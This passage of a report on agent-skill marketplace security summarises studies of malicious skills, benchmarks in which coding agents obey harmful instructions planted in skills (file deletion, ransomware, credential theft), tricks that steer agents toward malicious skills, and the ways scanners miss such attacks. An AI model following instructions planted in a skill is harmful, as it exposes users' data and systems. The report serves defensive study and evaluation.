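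| ESET, July | Nearly 900,000 from public repositories | Skills that ESET blocked as malicious | Over 3,000 (about 0.3%) |
| Pandey and colleagues, October | 6,309 of middling popularity | Skills with serious exposure, whatever the author's intent | About 25% |
| Pandey and colleagues, October | The same 6,309 | Skills with a high threat score, according to software | About 5% |
| VirusTotal, October | 35,878 that people or programs submitted | Skills that VirusTotal classified as malicious | 6,637 (18.5%) |

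### Installing one skill or fifty

For someone installing one skill, the vulnerability figure is more informative. A skill from a broad marketplace that is not under attack has roughly a 1 in 4 chance of having a weakness and well under a 1 in 100 chance of being malicious. The skill itself matters more than these averages, and one person can check it by reading its folder, since most malicious skills do not hide what they do.

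A single malicious skill can expose every password on the computer, and the chance of installing one grows with the number of skills installed. If a share *p* of skills is malicious and someone picks fifty at random, the chance of getting at least one malicious skill is 1 − (1 − *p*)^50. That is about 8% at the 0.16% rate that Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed, 15% at ESET's rate of 1 in 300, and 62% at Snyk's 1.9%. The vulnerability figure is less useful for deciding whether to install fifty skills, because about 13 of them would have a weakness and at least one is practically certain to.

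Real users don't pick skills at random, so these percentages are only a guide. Someone looking for skills for well-known brands would have been more likely to encounter the publisher of the 85 imitations than someone looking for a dice roller. Choosing the most used skills probably lowers the risk, at least where attackers can't inflate the download counts. If fifty employees at a company each install one skill, all different, an attacker has fifty chances to get in, much as if one person had installed all fifty.

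## Experiments: do agents refuse harmful skills on their own?

Installing a malicious skill would be much less dangerous if the agent noticed the harmful part and refused to follow it. Agents sometimes refuse, but in experiments published between February and August 2026, most models followed harmful skills often, and models differed widely. In one benchmark, 27% of attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 and 86% against GPT-5.4.

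### Plainly harmful instructions and ambiguous ones

*Skill-Inject* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark, a fixed set of test cases for comparing models. Its 202 cases are built from 23 skills. In each case, an agent receives an ordinary job, such as editing a document, and a legitimate skill into which the researchers have inserted a harmful instruction. The agent works in an isolated container. A separate language model then reviews the commands the agent ran and the files it changed to judge whether the agent carried out the harmful instruction.

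Some of the instructions are harmful in any setting, such as those to delete all the user's files, encrypt them for ransom or send a fraudulent email to every contact. Others are harmful only in some contexts. For example, one tells the agent to copy each document to a particular server after editing it, which is a sensible backup if the server belongs to the user's employer but theft if it belongs to a stranger. The researchers therefore ran the ambiguous cases under three conditions: with no guidance, with a note in the agent's standing instructions authorising the action, and with a note there warning against it.

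The table gives the percentage of cases in which eight of the models carried out the inserted instruction.

| Model | Plainly harmful | Ambiguous, no guidance | Ambiguous, authorised | Ambiguous, warned against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 68.3 | 57.6 | 74.8 | 45.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2 | 67.6 | 85.6 | 56.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3 | 32.4 | 30.9 | 24.5 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 42.7 | 59.7 | 53.2 | 25.9 |
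| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.7 | 46.0 | 68.3 | 42.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.3 | 30.2 | 21.6 | 6.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.9 | 26.6 | 1.4 | 7.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.5 | 8.6 | 12.2 | 2.9 |

These figures come from the paper's detailed results and conflict with its discussion, which gives higher rates for ambiguous instructions without guidance, from 41% for Haiku 4.5 to 79% for Gemini 3 Flash.

The eight models carried out 38% of the plainly harmful instructions on average, and 41% of the ambiguous ones when they had no guidance. The comparison is rough because the two groups of instructions are not matched, but the agents don't seem to have been much more likely to refuse when the harm was obvious.

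An ideal agent would always carry out an ambiguous instruction when authorised and never after a warning, so its compliance rates would differ by 100 percentage points. The largest difference measured was just under 30 points, for GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. Opus 4.5 complied less often when authorised than after a warning, so its low rates seem to come more from general suspicion than from judging the context.

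A model can also have a low rate of following harmful instructions because it does less of everything. In the cases without guidance, Haiku 4.5 finished only 65% of its users' tasks, compared with 96% for Opus 4.5. GPT-4 had the lowest rate of all the models, which the researchers attributed to its inability to take in long skill files, so that it missed the harmful instruction along with the useful ones.

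Agents were more easily fooled when the harmful part was in a script. For ambiguous instructions, attacks in scripts succeeded 71.8% of the time, compared with 53.8% for attacks in the text of SKILL.md. In many cases the model ran the script without reading it.

### When an agent only says it will obey

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, report higher rates, but they measured something different. They took 471 commands that security teams use to imitate real attacks and had six language models write a harmless-sounding description of each. The resulting 2,826 skills each presented the command as routine preparation. In every test, they asked two coding agents to review the project's files and skills and then build a simple web app.

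The attack succeeded in 95.5% to 96.1% of completed runs of Gemini CLI with Gemini 3 Flash, and in 71.6% to 74.0% of those of Qwen Code. The lower figures count runs that a majority of three small language models classified as successful attacks from the transcripts. The higher figures add runs that the majority missed, in which the agent clearly announced that it would run the command.

Yang and colleagues counted an attack as successful even if the agent only announced that it would run the harmful command. They could confirm that the command ran in only one of 5,629 runs. They attribute this to their set-up, which cut each run off after 120 seconds and used a restrictive sandbox. This is plausible, but it means that the percentages measure how willing the agents were to obey and are weak evidence of how much damage would have followed. The researchers treat their rates as a lower bound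 on the risk, which is hard to justify when only one command was confirmed to have run.

The result for Qwen Code is also less certain than its narrow range suggests. Its rate was 22%, 72% or 95%, depending on which of the three models judged the transcripts. Qwen often mentioned the harmful step and then moved on to the web app without making clear whether it would return to that step. One researcher read 180 of the disputed transcripts, and that check supports a rate of about 71%, give or take roughly five points.

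In these tests, the researchers set both agents to approve every action automatically, without the prompts that might have interrupted a real user's session. No human oversaw the agents, so apart from the sandbox, the only safeguard was the model's own judgement.

The agents seldom exercised that judgement. The attack failed in 843 runs, and in only 112 of them (2% of all runs) did the agent recognise a threat. In 421 it never mentioned the harmful step, and in 236 it mentioned the step but neither agreed nor refused to carry it out. In the remaining 74, all with Qwen Code, the agent skipped the step as irrelevant to a web app. Most of the failed attacks are therefore weak evidence that the agents were cautious, and a more thorough agent might have carried out the harmful step.

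Qwen Code complied with 38.5% of commands that send data off the computer, compared with 95.5% for Gemini CLI. Both agents complied more often with commands that resemble ordinary administration, such as listing what is on a machine. Some of those commands would be harmless in another setting, so failing to refuse them is less serious than failing to refuse data theft.

### Attacks that did their damage

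*SkillHarm* (Ning, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran 687 attacks against eight models, each inside a coding agent such as Claude Code or Codex. After each run, a program checked whether the harm itself had occurred by inspecting the test computer for the result the attacker wanted, such as an altered report or private data sent to an outside address.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Success rate when the agent used the harmful file | Runs with an explicit refusal |
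|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 86.3% | 90.7% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.4% | 85.6% | 4.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.8% | 81.7% | 0.6% |
| Qwen-3.6 27B | 53.9% | 68.4% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.4% | 62.6% | 25.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.0% | 62.9% | 3.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 48.8% | 62.0% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 27.4% | 41.3% | 37.8% |

Some attacks failed only because the agent never opened the harmful file, as in Yang and colleagues' tests. When the agent did open it, attacks succeeded more often for every model. Opus 4.7 refused most often, but about two in five attacks still worked when it used the file.

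Ning and colleagues had a coding agent build the attacks, revise any that a detector flagged as suspicious, and place them in files that agents often open. They then discarded attacks that could not work. The rates therefore show how models respond to a capable attacker, and would probably overstate the success of the many crude copies on ClawHub.

In another 192 attacks, the skill did nothing harmful during the user's first task but altered itself to cause damage when the agent used it again for a second task. These attacks succeeded less often (69.3% for GPT-5.4 and 9.4% for Opus 4.7), since both steps had to work. An agent that judges each task separately has little reason to object to the first one, and refusals were also rarer. Sonnet 4.6 refused in only 2.1% of these cases, compared with 25.3% of the simpler attacks.

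The user may not notice anything wrong, because the agent may also complete the task they asked for. In runs where a simpler attack succeeded, the agent did so 48% of the time on average across six of the models.

### When the agent picks the skill

In all these tests, the harmful skill was already in place. An agent with access to a large catalogue can also find one by itself. Suppose a user asks it to remove personal details from a customer list. The agent searches the catalogue, compares the descriptions of the shortlisted skills and loads one. If it is free to install what it finds, no person is involved in choosing the skill.

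In July, *Agent Skill Security* (Badhe, Chung and Tiwari, 2026) tested this process in stages, from a skill's admission to a catalogue to its execution. The test used real skills from the marketplace SkillsMP and malicious ones made for the study. The agent, which ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash, chose from a shortlist of five skills. It could see each skill's name, description and requested permissions, but not its instructions.

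At admission, a combination of fixed rules and a language model let through 7.9% of the malicious skills and rejected two of ten harmless ones. The test used only 35 malicious skills, and 7.9% of 35 is not a whole number, so the figure may be an average of several runs.

A malicious skill next had to reach the search system's shortlist of five. An attacker who published several versions, with descriptions tuned for that system, got at least one onto the shortlist for 91.8% of 440 requests. With cruder methods, the rate was between 12% and 43%.

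The agent chose a shortlisted skill with made-up ratings and endorsements in 68 of 149 selections (45.6%), compared with about 20% expected from picking at random from five. When the description instead made false claims, such as that the skill worked faster or kept data on the computer, the agent chose it 27.3% of the time. Openly ordering the agent to choose the skill worked in only 4.7% of cases, perhaps because models seem to have had more training against such commands than against advertising.

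The false claims may have been more effective overall than the fake endorsements. The agent selected the malicious skill less often per chance with false claims, but it had 385 chances to do so, compared with 149 with fake endorsements. If each test started from the same 440 requests, as the set-up suggests, the agent selected the malicious skill in 24% of all requests with false claims and 15% with fake endorsements.

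This weakness is comparatively easy to reduce. Before the agent saw the shortlist, Badhe and colleagues had a language model rewrite the skill descriptions in neutral terms and remove skills that requested powerful permissions without a stated reason. The agent then chose skills with fake endorsements in 8.7% of selections and skills with false claims in none.

In the final stage, all 250 harmful action sequences ran to completion when nothing monitored them. This result does not show whether agents would refuse, because the researchers used simulated tools and a fixed sequence of steps, and the model had no opportunity to object. They also tested each stage separately and with different attacks, so multiplying the stages' percentages would not give the chance that a real attack succeeds from start to finish.

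Many agents choose only from skills that someone has already installed, so they are less exposed than the one in this study. Even for these agents, a skill's description affects how often attacks succeed. In *Skill-Inject*, attacks succeeded 39% of the time, on average across three models, when attackers could change only a skill's instructions, and 53% when they could also add a sentence to its description.

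### Why refusal is hard

A model can learn to ignore instructions in a web page or an email, but Li and colleagues point out that a skill consists of instructions. An agent that ignored them to stay safe from malicious skills would be unable to use good ones.

The agent has to judge each instruction instead, and it often lacks the information to do so. The backup instruction doesn't show who owns the server. A human employee could ask IT or recognise the company's address, but the agent may have only what is written in the skill. *Skill-Inject* concludes that agents lack a well-founded idea of what the user or employer has authorised.

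Giving the agent that information in writing doesn't always help. When a note in the standing instructions authorised the backup, Opus 4.5 sometimes decided that the note was part of the attack. This counted as an error because the note represented a genuine company policy, but it was understandable, since the model couldn't check who had written the note and the server's address looked unfamiliar. The researchers admit that they didn't try to make the wording seem especially innocent, although several other versions didn't reliably help either.

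Actions that are reasonable on their own can also cause harm in combination. One skill may legitimately need to read a confidential file, and another to send email. Together they can send the file to an outsider, even if each stays within its requested permissions.

Suspicion can also make an agent less useful. Opus 4.7 completed 61.4% of its users' tasks with clean skills but only 47.6% with the poisoned versions, a much larger drop than for most of the other models. Ning and colleagues suggest that when it rejected a suspicious skill, it sometimes gave up the useful parts as well. That loss is worth accepting if the skill is malicious, but the same caution would be a nuisance if it led the agent to reject legitimate skills, which this comparison did not measure.

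### Do better models and warnings help?

The best argument for relying on the agent's judgement is that some models already do far better than others, which suggests that training can make a large difference. Opus 4.7 stopped or missed nearly three-quarters of the attacks in *SkillHarm*, and attacks succeeded about half as often against it as against Sonnet 4.6 in the same coding agent.

Newer models have not always been safer. In *Skill-Inject*, Gemini 3 Flash with no guidance carried out 67.6% of the ambiguous instructions, up from 37.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In *SkillHarm*, GPT-5.5 did only about five points better than GPT-5.4. Ning and colleagues warn that general progress can increase the danger, because an agent that uses skills more thoroughly is also more likely to reach the harmful part.

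*SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which contains 155 attacks across 47 tasks, found that the pattern of failures depended on the combination of the model and the software that runs it. A model that does well in one agent may therefore not do well in another.

There is less evidence on the latest models. In *FrontierBreach*, PromptArmor, a company that sells AI security, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. It says no other known benchmark has successfully attacked that model. If so, Gemini 4 Carbon is probably much harder to attack than the Gemini models in the earlier experiments, but it is not immune. The benchmark covers attacks on business tasks in general, and skills are only one of the routes it tests, so its overall success rates are not directly comparable with those above.

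Warnings helped a good deal in one experiment and little in another. In *Skill-Inject*, a warning cut GPT-5.2's compliance with ambiguous instructions from 30.2% to 6.5% but barely changed Gemini 3 Pro's. Ning and colleagues added a warning about malicious skills to the agents' standing instructions, but more than 70% of attacks still succeeded in nearly all configurations. They ran this test on attacks that had already proved effective, which partly explains the high rate.

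The wording of the warnings probably explains some of the difference too. *Skill-Inject* warned about the specific kind of action in each case, such as sending files to unapproved destinations, whereas Ning and colleagues warned about harmful skills in general. A company that wants to use warnings should therefore state concrete rules about data and destinations. But it can't write a rule for every attack in advance, and even with the specific warnings, Gemini 3 Flash carried out more than half of the harmful instructions.

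### What approval prompts can add

Software can block every risky action until a person approves it, even if the agent doesn't recognise an attack. In Badhe and colleagues' tests, a monitor outside the model required human approval before any file deletion and blocked all 50 unauthorised attempts. Yang and colleagues recommend requiring approval for commands and changes to the agent's environment. They ran their own tests with approval switched off, so the 96% for Gemini CLI doesn't measure the rate for a user who checks each command.

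These experiments don't show how much protection human approval adds, because none of them had real users deciding whether to approve an action. A prompt that names only a script gives users little information for that decision, and people also tire of being asked. Ning and colleagues tried having a language model allow or block each step instead, but found it hard to catch most of the harmful actions without also blocking many harmless ones.

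The timing of the prompt also matters. Li and colleagues describe a December 2025 demonstration in which security researchers ran live ransomware through a skill that the user had approved only once.

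## Automated scanning on ClawHub, skills.sh and in open-source tools

Agents often follow harmful skills, so the scans that ClawHub and skills.sh run beforehand are important. The best scanners caught more than 90% of malicious skills in tests published in 2026, but results depend heavily on the settings and the test set. A widely used scanner from Cisco caught anywhere from 2.5% to 95%. Flagging a skill also doesn't always stop people from installing it.

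### Five ways to check one skill

A hypothetical skill called tidy-text has a script that corrects spacing and capital letters in documents, as described. The script also reads cloud service credentials stored on the user's computer and sends them to an outside address. Scanners have five main ways to detect this.

The simplest method compares the skill's files with known malware, usually by hash. This is quick and rarely raises a false alarm, but it only works if somebody has already reported the malware, and the tidy-text script is new. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested VirusTotal, which pools the verdicts of many antivirus engines, on 3,944 malicious skills. Most were AI-generated examples of many kinds of attack, and VirusTotal caught only 21.6% of them all. It caught 87.9% of the 703 that came from real marketplaces, because most of those delivered conventional malware,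 but it caught only three of the 33 real skills that stole credentials, as tidy-text does.

VirusTotal flagged only 4 of the 4,000 popular ClawHub skills that the researchers treated as harmless. Its false-positive rate on unscreened skills is probably higher, since these skills had already passed ClawHub's screening, which included VirusTotal.

Rules for suspicious patterns can detect malware that no one has seen before. In tidy-text, one rule would match the line that opens the credentials file and another the line that contacts an outside address. A legitimate backup tool might set off both rules. Rules are also poor at recognising harmful requests in ordinary language. In *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested Cisco's and NVIDIA's rules on a set of attacks written mainly as plain instructions. Cisco's rules caught 7.5% of the attacks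 and NVIDIA's caught 11.8%.

Some scanners also trace data through the code, from where the program reads a value to where it uses it. For tidy-text, the trace would show that the credentials themselves leave the computer, which two separate pattern matches can't establish. The method only works for programming languages the scanner can analyse, and there is nothing to trace if the agent sends the data itself by following instructions in SKILL.md. A trace also doesn't prove theft, because legitimate programs send a password or key to the service that issued it.

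A language model can compare the skill's behaviour with its stated purpose. A text formatter does not need to read cloud credentials, and this mismatch distinguishes tidy-text from the backup tool. On the same set of plain-language attacks, adding the model Qwen3.6 raised the share caught by Cisco's scanner from 7.5% to 96.8% and the share caught by NVIDIA's from 11.8% to 64.5%.

The model's answer can change from one run to the next. Yang, Ying and colleagues ran each scanner three times on an especially difficult set of real skills. The verdict changed at least once for 16.3% of the skills with Cisco's scanner, 57.4% with NVIDIA's and 64.3% with one from Tencent. Overall accuracy barely changed in most cases, so a marketplace that looked only at averages wouldn't notice the inconsistency. But an attacker whose malicious skill is rejected may be able to get it past an unstable scanner by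 resubmitting it.

The last method is a trial run in a sandbox with fake credentials and a document to format. If the tidy-text script reads the credentials and tries to send them, the scanner has direct evidence, regardless of how the code is written. But *SkillSentry* (2026) points out that the sandbox may lack the file or service response that triggers hidden behaviour, and that the agent might have taken the same action without the skill. The research scanner it describes therefore adapts the test environment to each skill and repeats the task without the skill.

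### What a bad verdict does

ClawHub began checking skills with VirusTotal in February 2026. VirusTotal first looked up the hash of the whole skill. If VirusTotal had no stored analysis, a model based on Google's Gemini read the instructions and scripts. OpenClaw automatically approved skills with a benign verdict, put a warning on suspicious ones and blocked downloads of malicious ones. It also rescanned every active skill daily, in case a clean one had become malicious.

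ClawHub's own model-based check, ClawScan, has since taken over the main decision. ClawHub's *Safety and Operations*, an earlier version of the documentation, still included VirusTotal's results as supporting information. The current version, OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, omits VirusTotal and lists NVIDIA's SkillSpector, Tencent's A.I.G (also called AI-Infra-Guard) and a ClawScan risk analysis that takes the other two tools' findings into account. The open-source release of ClawScan uses GPT-5.5 as the judge in its settings for ClawHub.

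ClawScan mainly checks whether a skill's contents and requested access match what a user would expect from its description. A powerful skill can therefore pass if its description discloses what it does. The audit page shows a risk level for how much the skill could affect and a separate status for what the user should do. A skill for publishing articles might have medium risk and the status "Review" without being malicious.

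The statuses "Review" and "Warn" are only labels. On the current page, ClawHub tells users not to install a skill marked "Malicious", but doesn't specify whether it still blocks the download, as it did under the February rules. A.I.G cannot block a skill on its own. Letting a single scanner decide could block too many skills. Of about 84,500 SkillSpector reports that Yang, Ying and colleagues collected from ClawHub, 45.8% recommended against installation, and blocking all of those skills would have removed nearly half the catalogue.

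On skills.sh, users can still install a skill that has been flagged as malicious. The marketplace uses scanners from three security companies, Gen, Socket and Snyk, and Snyk (2026) announced its part on 17 February. Vercel, which runs the site, says in *Automated security audits now available for skills.sh* that skills flagged as malicious disappear from search results and the leaderboard. Anyone with a direct link can still reach them and sees a warning before installation.

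The labels can also conflict. On 25 March 2026, Gen Agent Trust Hub's *socket-scan* (2026) passed a skill published by Socket, while Snyk's *socket-scan* (2026) failed it because of a key in its examples, which Gen had recognised as a public demonstration key.

Cisco's skill-scanner and NVIDIA's SkillSpector are open-source programs that anyone can run before installing a skill. Both combine rules with an optional language model. SkillSpector accepts a repository, a web link, a compressed archive or a folder, and can check whether the skill relies on outside packages with known vulnerabilities. Unless a company builds these tools into its installation process, their verdicts are only advice, and an employee who forgets to run the scanner gets no protection. Yang, Ying and colleagues found no scanner on SkillsMP, which lists over four million skill files, or on skills.rest, so skills from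 those sites also go unchecked unless the user scans them.

### How many malicious skills the scanners catch

Yang, Ying and colleagues tested six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills from seven collections. They could include only tools with public source code, which ruled out the three scanners on skills.sh. The ranges in the table span the results with three language models.

| Scanner | Where it is used | Method | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
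|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's rule engine | ClawHub | Rules | 7.4% | 0% |
| Cisco skill-scanner | SkillMD marketplace | Rules | 36.1% | 12.0% |
| Cisco skill-scanner | SkillMD marketplace | Rules and a model | 88.1–95.1% | 16.6–17.8% |
| SkillSpector | ClawHub, SkillMD | Rules | 52.0% | 17.3% |
| SkillSpector | ClawHub, SkillMD | Rules and a model | 68.7–94.2% | 7.0–22.2% |
| A.I.G | ClawHub | A model working as an agent | 79.8–87.5% | 7.3–13.6% |
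| skillscan-security | No marketplace | Rules | 85.1% | 50.4% |
| skill-vetter | No marketplace | A model working as an agent | 92.4–94.6% | 6.3–30.8% |

The researchers tested two scanners both with and without a language model. Adding a model improved both scanners, but its effect on false alarms depended on the scanner's design. Cisco's scanner can add the model's findings but never drops a match from its own rules, so the model could add false alarms but not remove them. SkillSpector has the model review every finding and discard doubtful ones. This reduced false alarms with two of the three models, but it also removed some correct findings.

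The 7.4% figure is for ClawHub's rule engine alone, which is one part of the audit and calls a skill malicious only in clear cases. The researchers tested ClawHub's scanners separately, so their results don't show how many malicious skills the complete audit would catch.

The test was also easier than real screening in one respect, because the researchers left out real skills whose intent they couldn't determine. Even people found it hard to decide what counts as malicious. When the researchers reviewed the 157 skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues had confirmed as malicious, they agreed on only 95 and classified 34 as harmless. If they are right, the confirmed share of malicious skills in that audit falls from 0.16% to about 0.10%.

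Other tests of Cisco's scanner produced very different figures. Without a language model, it caught 35.6% of the malicious skills in Guo, Jia and colleagues' test but only 2.5% in *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests scanners on skills from unfamiliar sources. SkillSpector's rules caught none in that benchmark. In *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), Cisco's scanner caught 91%, also without a model, mainly because the researchers counted a single alert of any severity as a malicious verdict. By that standard, the scanner also flagged 33 of 60 harmless skills.

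Developers' own figures can be much better than independent ones. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) reports that its scanner, SkillFortify, caught 92.59% of attacks in its own benchmark, with no false alarms on 270 harmless skills. In *MaliciousSkillBench*, SkillFortify caught 25.3% and flagged half of the harmless skills. Snyk reported that its scanner caught 90–100%, with no false alarms on 100 harmless skills, but Guo, Jia and colleagues measured 28.7%. The scanner caught 77.2% of the real malicious skills in their collection, so the lower figure partly reflects how many unusual attacks they had generated.

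A scanner by the software company Sentry, which used a language model, had the highest detection rate in that test, at 98.4%, but it also flagged 23.4% of the harmless skills. Most scanners did worse when the attack was entirely in the instructions. A.I.G caught 99.2% of the attacks in code but 74.8% of those in instructions, and only 35.8% of those that tried to put false or biased content into the agent's answers. Many of these are hard for either a person or a scanner to spot without knowledge of the subject.

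### Research scanners

*SkillProbe* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner that is itself a set of skills. An agent loads one skill to search for malicious patterns, another to compare the documentation with what the code does, and a third to look for dangerous combinations. The researchers ran it on the 2,500 most downloaded skills on ClawHub as of 16 March. It passed 9.9% with no findings and 59.8% with minor findings, and gave the remaining 30.4% only conditional approval. The paper's claim that over 90% of popular skills failed a rigorous audit is misleading, because the scanner approved most of those skills.

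Nobody had established which of the 2,500 skills were malicious, so these percentages aren't detection rates, and SkillProbe's rates of misses and false alarms are unknown. Its verdicts also depended on the language model it used. It fully approved 55% of the 20 most downloaded skills with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 95% with GPT-5.2-Codex. Sonnet may have detected more real problems or raised more false alarms.

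Truong-Le and colleagues tested their system on 80 skills labelled malicious and 60 labelled harmless, and their results make a good case for trial runs in a sandbox. When the system read only a skill's contents, it caught 54 of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 21 harmless ones. When it also had sandbox evidence, it caught 63 and wrongly flagged 5. Adding rule matches raised the number caught to 68, still with 5 false alarms. Cisco's scanner with a small language model also caught 68 but wrongly flagged 40 harmless skills.

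Some of the improvement may have come from better reading of the skills' files rather than from running the skills in a sandbox. Claude Opus 4.8 carried out the trial runs and examined each skill's files as it went. It skipped dangerous steps and recorded why, and the system used these records as evidence. Qwen3.5, which is probably a less capable model, made the final judgement. Having Opus 4.8 read the same skills without running them would have been a fairer test of the sandbox.

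*SkillSentry*, which also relies on trial runs, reports an average F1 score of 96.3% on ordinary tests. F1 combines precision and recall, so a scanner can't score well by flagging everything. The score fell to 86.3% for harmless skills that the researchers had made harmful, and to 93.0% for harmful skills they had changed to avoid detection.

*Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) describes another approach, in which a model examines only the few passages of a skill that seem most important. This method caught 109 of 131 confirmed malicious skills, compared with 81 when the model read each skill in full. Only the new method found the other 50, so the sample contains no malicious skill that both methods missed. If such skills exist, the true detection rates are lower. In a smaller sample of 65 malicious skills, SkillSpector caught 13 and Cisco's scanner 10.

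How a scanner uses the model's answer can matter as much as the model. *SkillGate* (2026) compared its scanner with another that used the same model on 1,650 skills, of which 9.1% were malicious. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, SkillGate scored 0.80 and the other scanner scored 0.33. The paper attributes the lower score to a cautious severity rule that could override the model's answer.

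### Why malicious skills still pass

In June 2026, the security firm Trail of Bits reported in *The sorry state of skill distribution* that it had got malicious test skills past every scanner it tried: ClawHub's, Cisco's and the three on skills.sh. Scanners that check skills one at a time can also miss harm that arises when skills are combined. In *Stealth Apart, Harm Together*, Zhu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) built 213 cases in which each skill passed a scanner alone, but the skills together led agents to cause harm in 89.4% of tests on average.

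Cost is one reason scanners miss harmful skills. At GPT-5.4's prices, scanning a skill cost about $0.03 with Cisco's tool and $0.55 with A.I.G, according to Yang, Ying and colleagues. A marketplace with a million skills would pay roughly $31,000 or $553,000 for one full scan, and would pay again for new versions. Trail of Bits argues that these costs encourage scanner makers to use weaker models and limit how much their scanners read.

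Those limits do cause scanners to miss attacks. In 66 tests, Cisco's scanner with a language model missed an attack entirely, and in 39 of them the model had never received the skill's main instructions because they were too long. Unit 42 found a skill on ClawHub that had exploited a scanning limit, which shows that attackers know about this weakness. Spending more isn't enough to fix it, since scans that used more text were no more accurate on average. A skill that is too long for a scanner to read in full should go to a person for review instead of passing.

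Scanners also leave some files unread. Trail of Bits found that Cisco's tool skipped certain files and treated others as unreadable, even though an agent might use them. The simplest remedy is to accept only file types the scanner can inspect. ClawHub already restricts file types, and Trail of Bits considers this a strong protection that hardly limits what honest authors can do.

Intent is harder to judge, because it can depend on facts outside the skill. A scanner, like the agents in *Skill-Inject*, cannot determine whether a backup server belongs to the user's employer or to a stranger. A legitimate skill can also look suspicious. Anthropic's skills for Office documents contain a workaround that loads extra code into another program, a technique that attackers also use. Cisco's scanner relied on the explanation in the skill and rated the problem low or medium. That explanation was true,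 but an attacker could write a false one.

A scanner can find the harmful part of a skill and still pass it. This was the most common kind of failure for scanners with a language model in Yang, Ying and colleagues' tests. A.I.G detected the attack and then dismissed it in 324 of its 412 misses. In one case, it found instructions to skew company valuations but classified them as a compliance issue, not a security threat. The model in skill-vetter often dismissed harmful instructions because the folder contained no code to carry them out, although an agent can follow them without code.

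Attackers also have an advantage in timing because they can test a skill against a public scanner and revise it until it passes, while the scanner stays the same. Keeping the scanner secret would slow them down, but they could still learn from the verdicts that marketplaces publish.

### What the scanner makers have changed

OpenClaw had admitted that its VirusTotal check could miss carefully worded prompt injection. ClawScan, SkillSpector and A.I.G address this weakness by examining what a skill instructs an agent to do. However, the current version of A.I.G can't inspect compiled Python files, so OpenClaw now rejects any skill that contains them until Tencent supplies a fix. ClawScan also checks for these files separately.

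Trail of Bits submitted two main changes to Cisco's scanner. One adds a strict mode that rejects skills with files outside the standard format. The other extends the scanner's full code checks, previously limited to Python and Bash, to JavaScript and TypeScript. The firm warns that neither change helps against a skill that follows the format but is worded so that the model treats a harmful action as legitimate.

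Better instructions for the model can help with that problem. Yang, Ying and colleagues revised skill-vetter's instructions to address the errors they had found, then tested it on new skills. With GPT-5.4, false alarms on one set of 150 harmless skills fell from about 66 to 9, and misses among 150 malicious ones fell from about 11 to 6. On a benchmark they had not used to develop the changes, misses fell from about 52 to 32 out of 154. With Qwen3.6, however, misses on that benchmark rose from about 109 to 114, so a marketplace that switches to a cheaper model needs to test its scanner again.

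## The study of 238,180 skills: why scanners disagree

Marketplaces have to judge skills that nobody has labelled, unlike the skills researchers use to measure a scanner's errors. In March 2026, Holzbauer and colleagues compared scanner verdicts across 238,180 skills. Individual scanners flagged between 3.79% and 41.93% of the skills, and they rarely flagged the same ones. The researchers then examined the projects surrounding a sample of flagged skills and found that nearly all of those projects looked ordinary.

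A later version of the study, *Context Matters*, won the best paper award at the first Workshop on Agent Skills, according to Netidee's *Best Paper Award @ Workshop on Agent Skills* (2026). The post and the paper's summary both report that scanners flag up to 46.8% of skills, but the highest rate in the paper's detailed results is 41.93%. The larger figure may come from an earlier count.

### How many skills each scanner flagged

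GitHub supplied the most skills (136,095), followed by skills.sh (125,928), SkillsDirectory (17,611) and ClawHub (16,755). The skills.sh total includes many unlisted skills that shared a repository with a listed one. Many skills appeared in more than one source, and 238,180 remained after the researchers removed duplicates.

The researchers collected the verdicts that ClawHub and skills.sh published. They also scanned skills from both sites with Cisco's scanner and a classifier they had built on GPT-5.3.

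| Marketplace | Scanner | Skills scanned | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub | OpenClaw's scanner | 14,244 | 41.93% |
| ClawHub | GPT-5.3 classifier | 16,424 | 38.81% |
| ClawHub | VirusTotal | 12,213 | 36.20% |
| ClawHub | Cisco | 16,745 | 16.74% |
| skills.sh | GPT-5.3 classifier | 52,577 | 27.28% |
| skills.sh | Cisco | 52,577 | 14.04% |
| skills.sh | Gen | 62,163 | 13.76% |
| skills.sh | Snyk | 46,414 | 7.69% |
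| skills.sh | Socket | 56,695 | 3.79% |

Most of the apparent difference in danger between ClawHub and skills.sh comes from the choice of scanner. The marketplaces' own scanners make ClawHub look several times as dangerous, but the two scanners that ran on both sites found a much smaller difference. Cisco's flagged 1.2 times as large a share of skills on ClawHub as on skills.sh, and the GPT-5.3 classifier flagged 1.4 times as large a share.

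The same scanner's flag rate can also change a great deal. In March, VirusTotal had flagged 4,421 skills on ClawHub. By 31 May, ClawHub had more than tripled in size, but *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reported only 5,225 flagged skills, or 7.75% of the 67,453 it examined. Neither study explains why the rate fell. VirusTotal may have passed nearly all the new skills or revised its older verdicts, and the two studies may have counted flags differently.

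At least one of the marketplace's scanners flagged 19.29% of skills on skills.sh, but 45.89% of repositories contained a flagged skill, because a repository often holds many skills and any of them can be flagged. Among repositories with more than 1,000 installations, the share was 61.40%. A company that blocked every repository containing a flagged skill would lose access to nearly half of all repositories, including most of the popular ones.

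### Thirty-three skills in common

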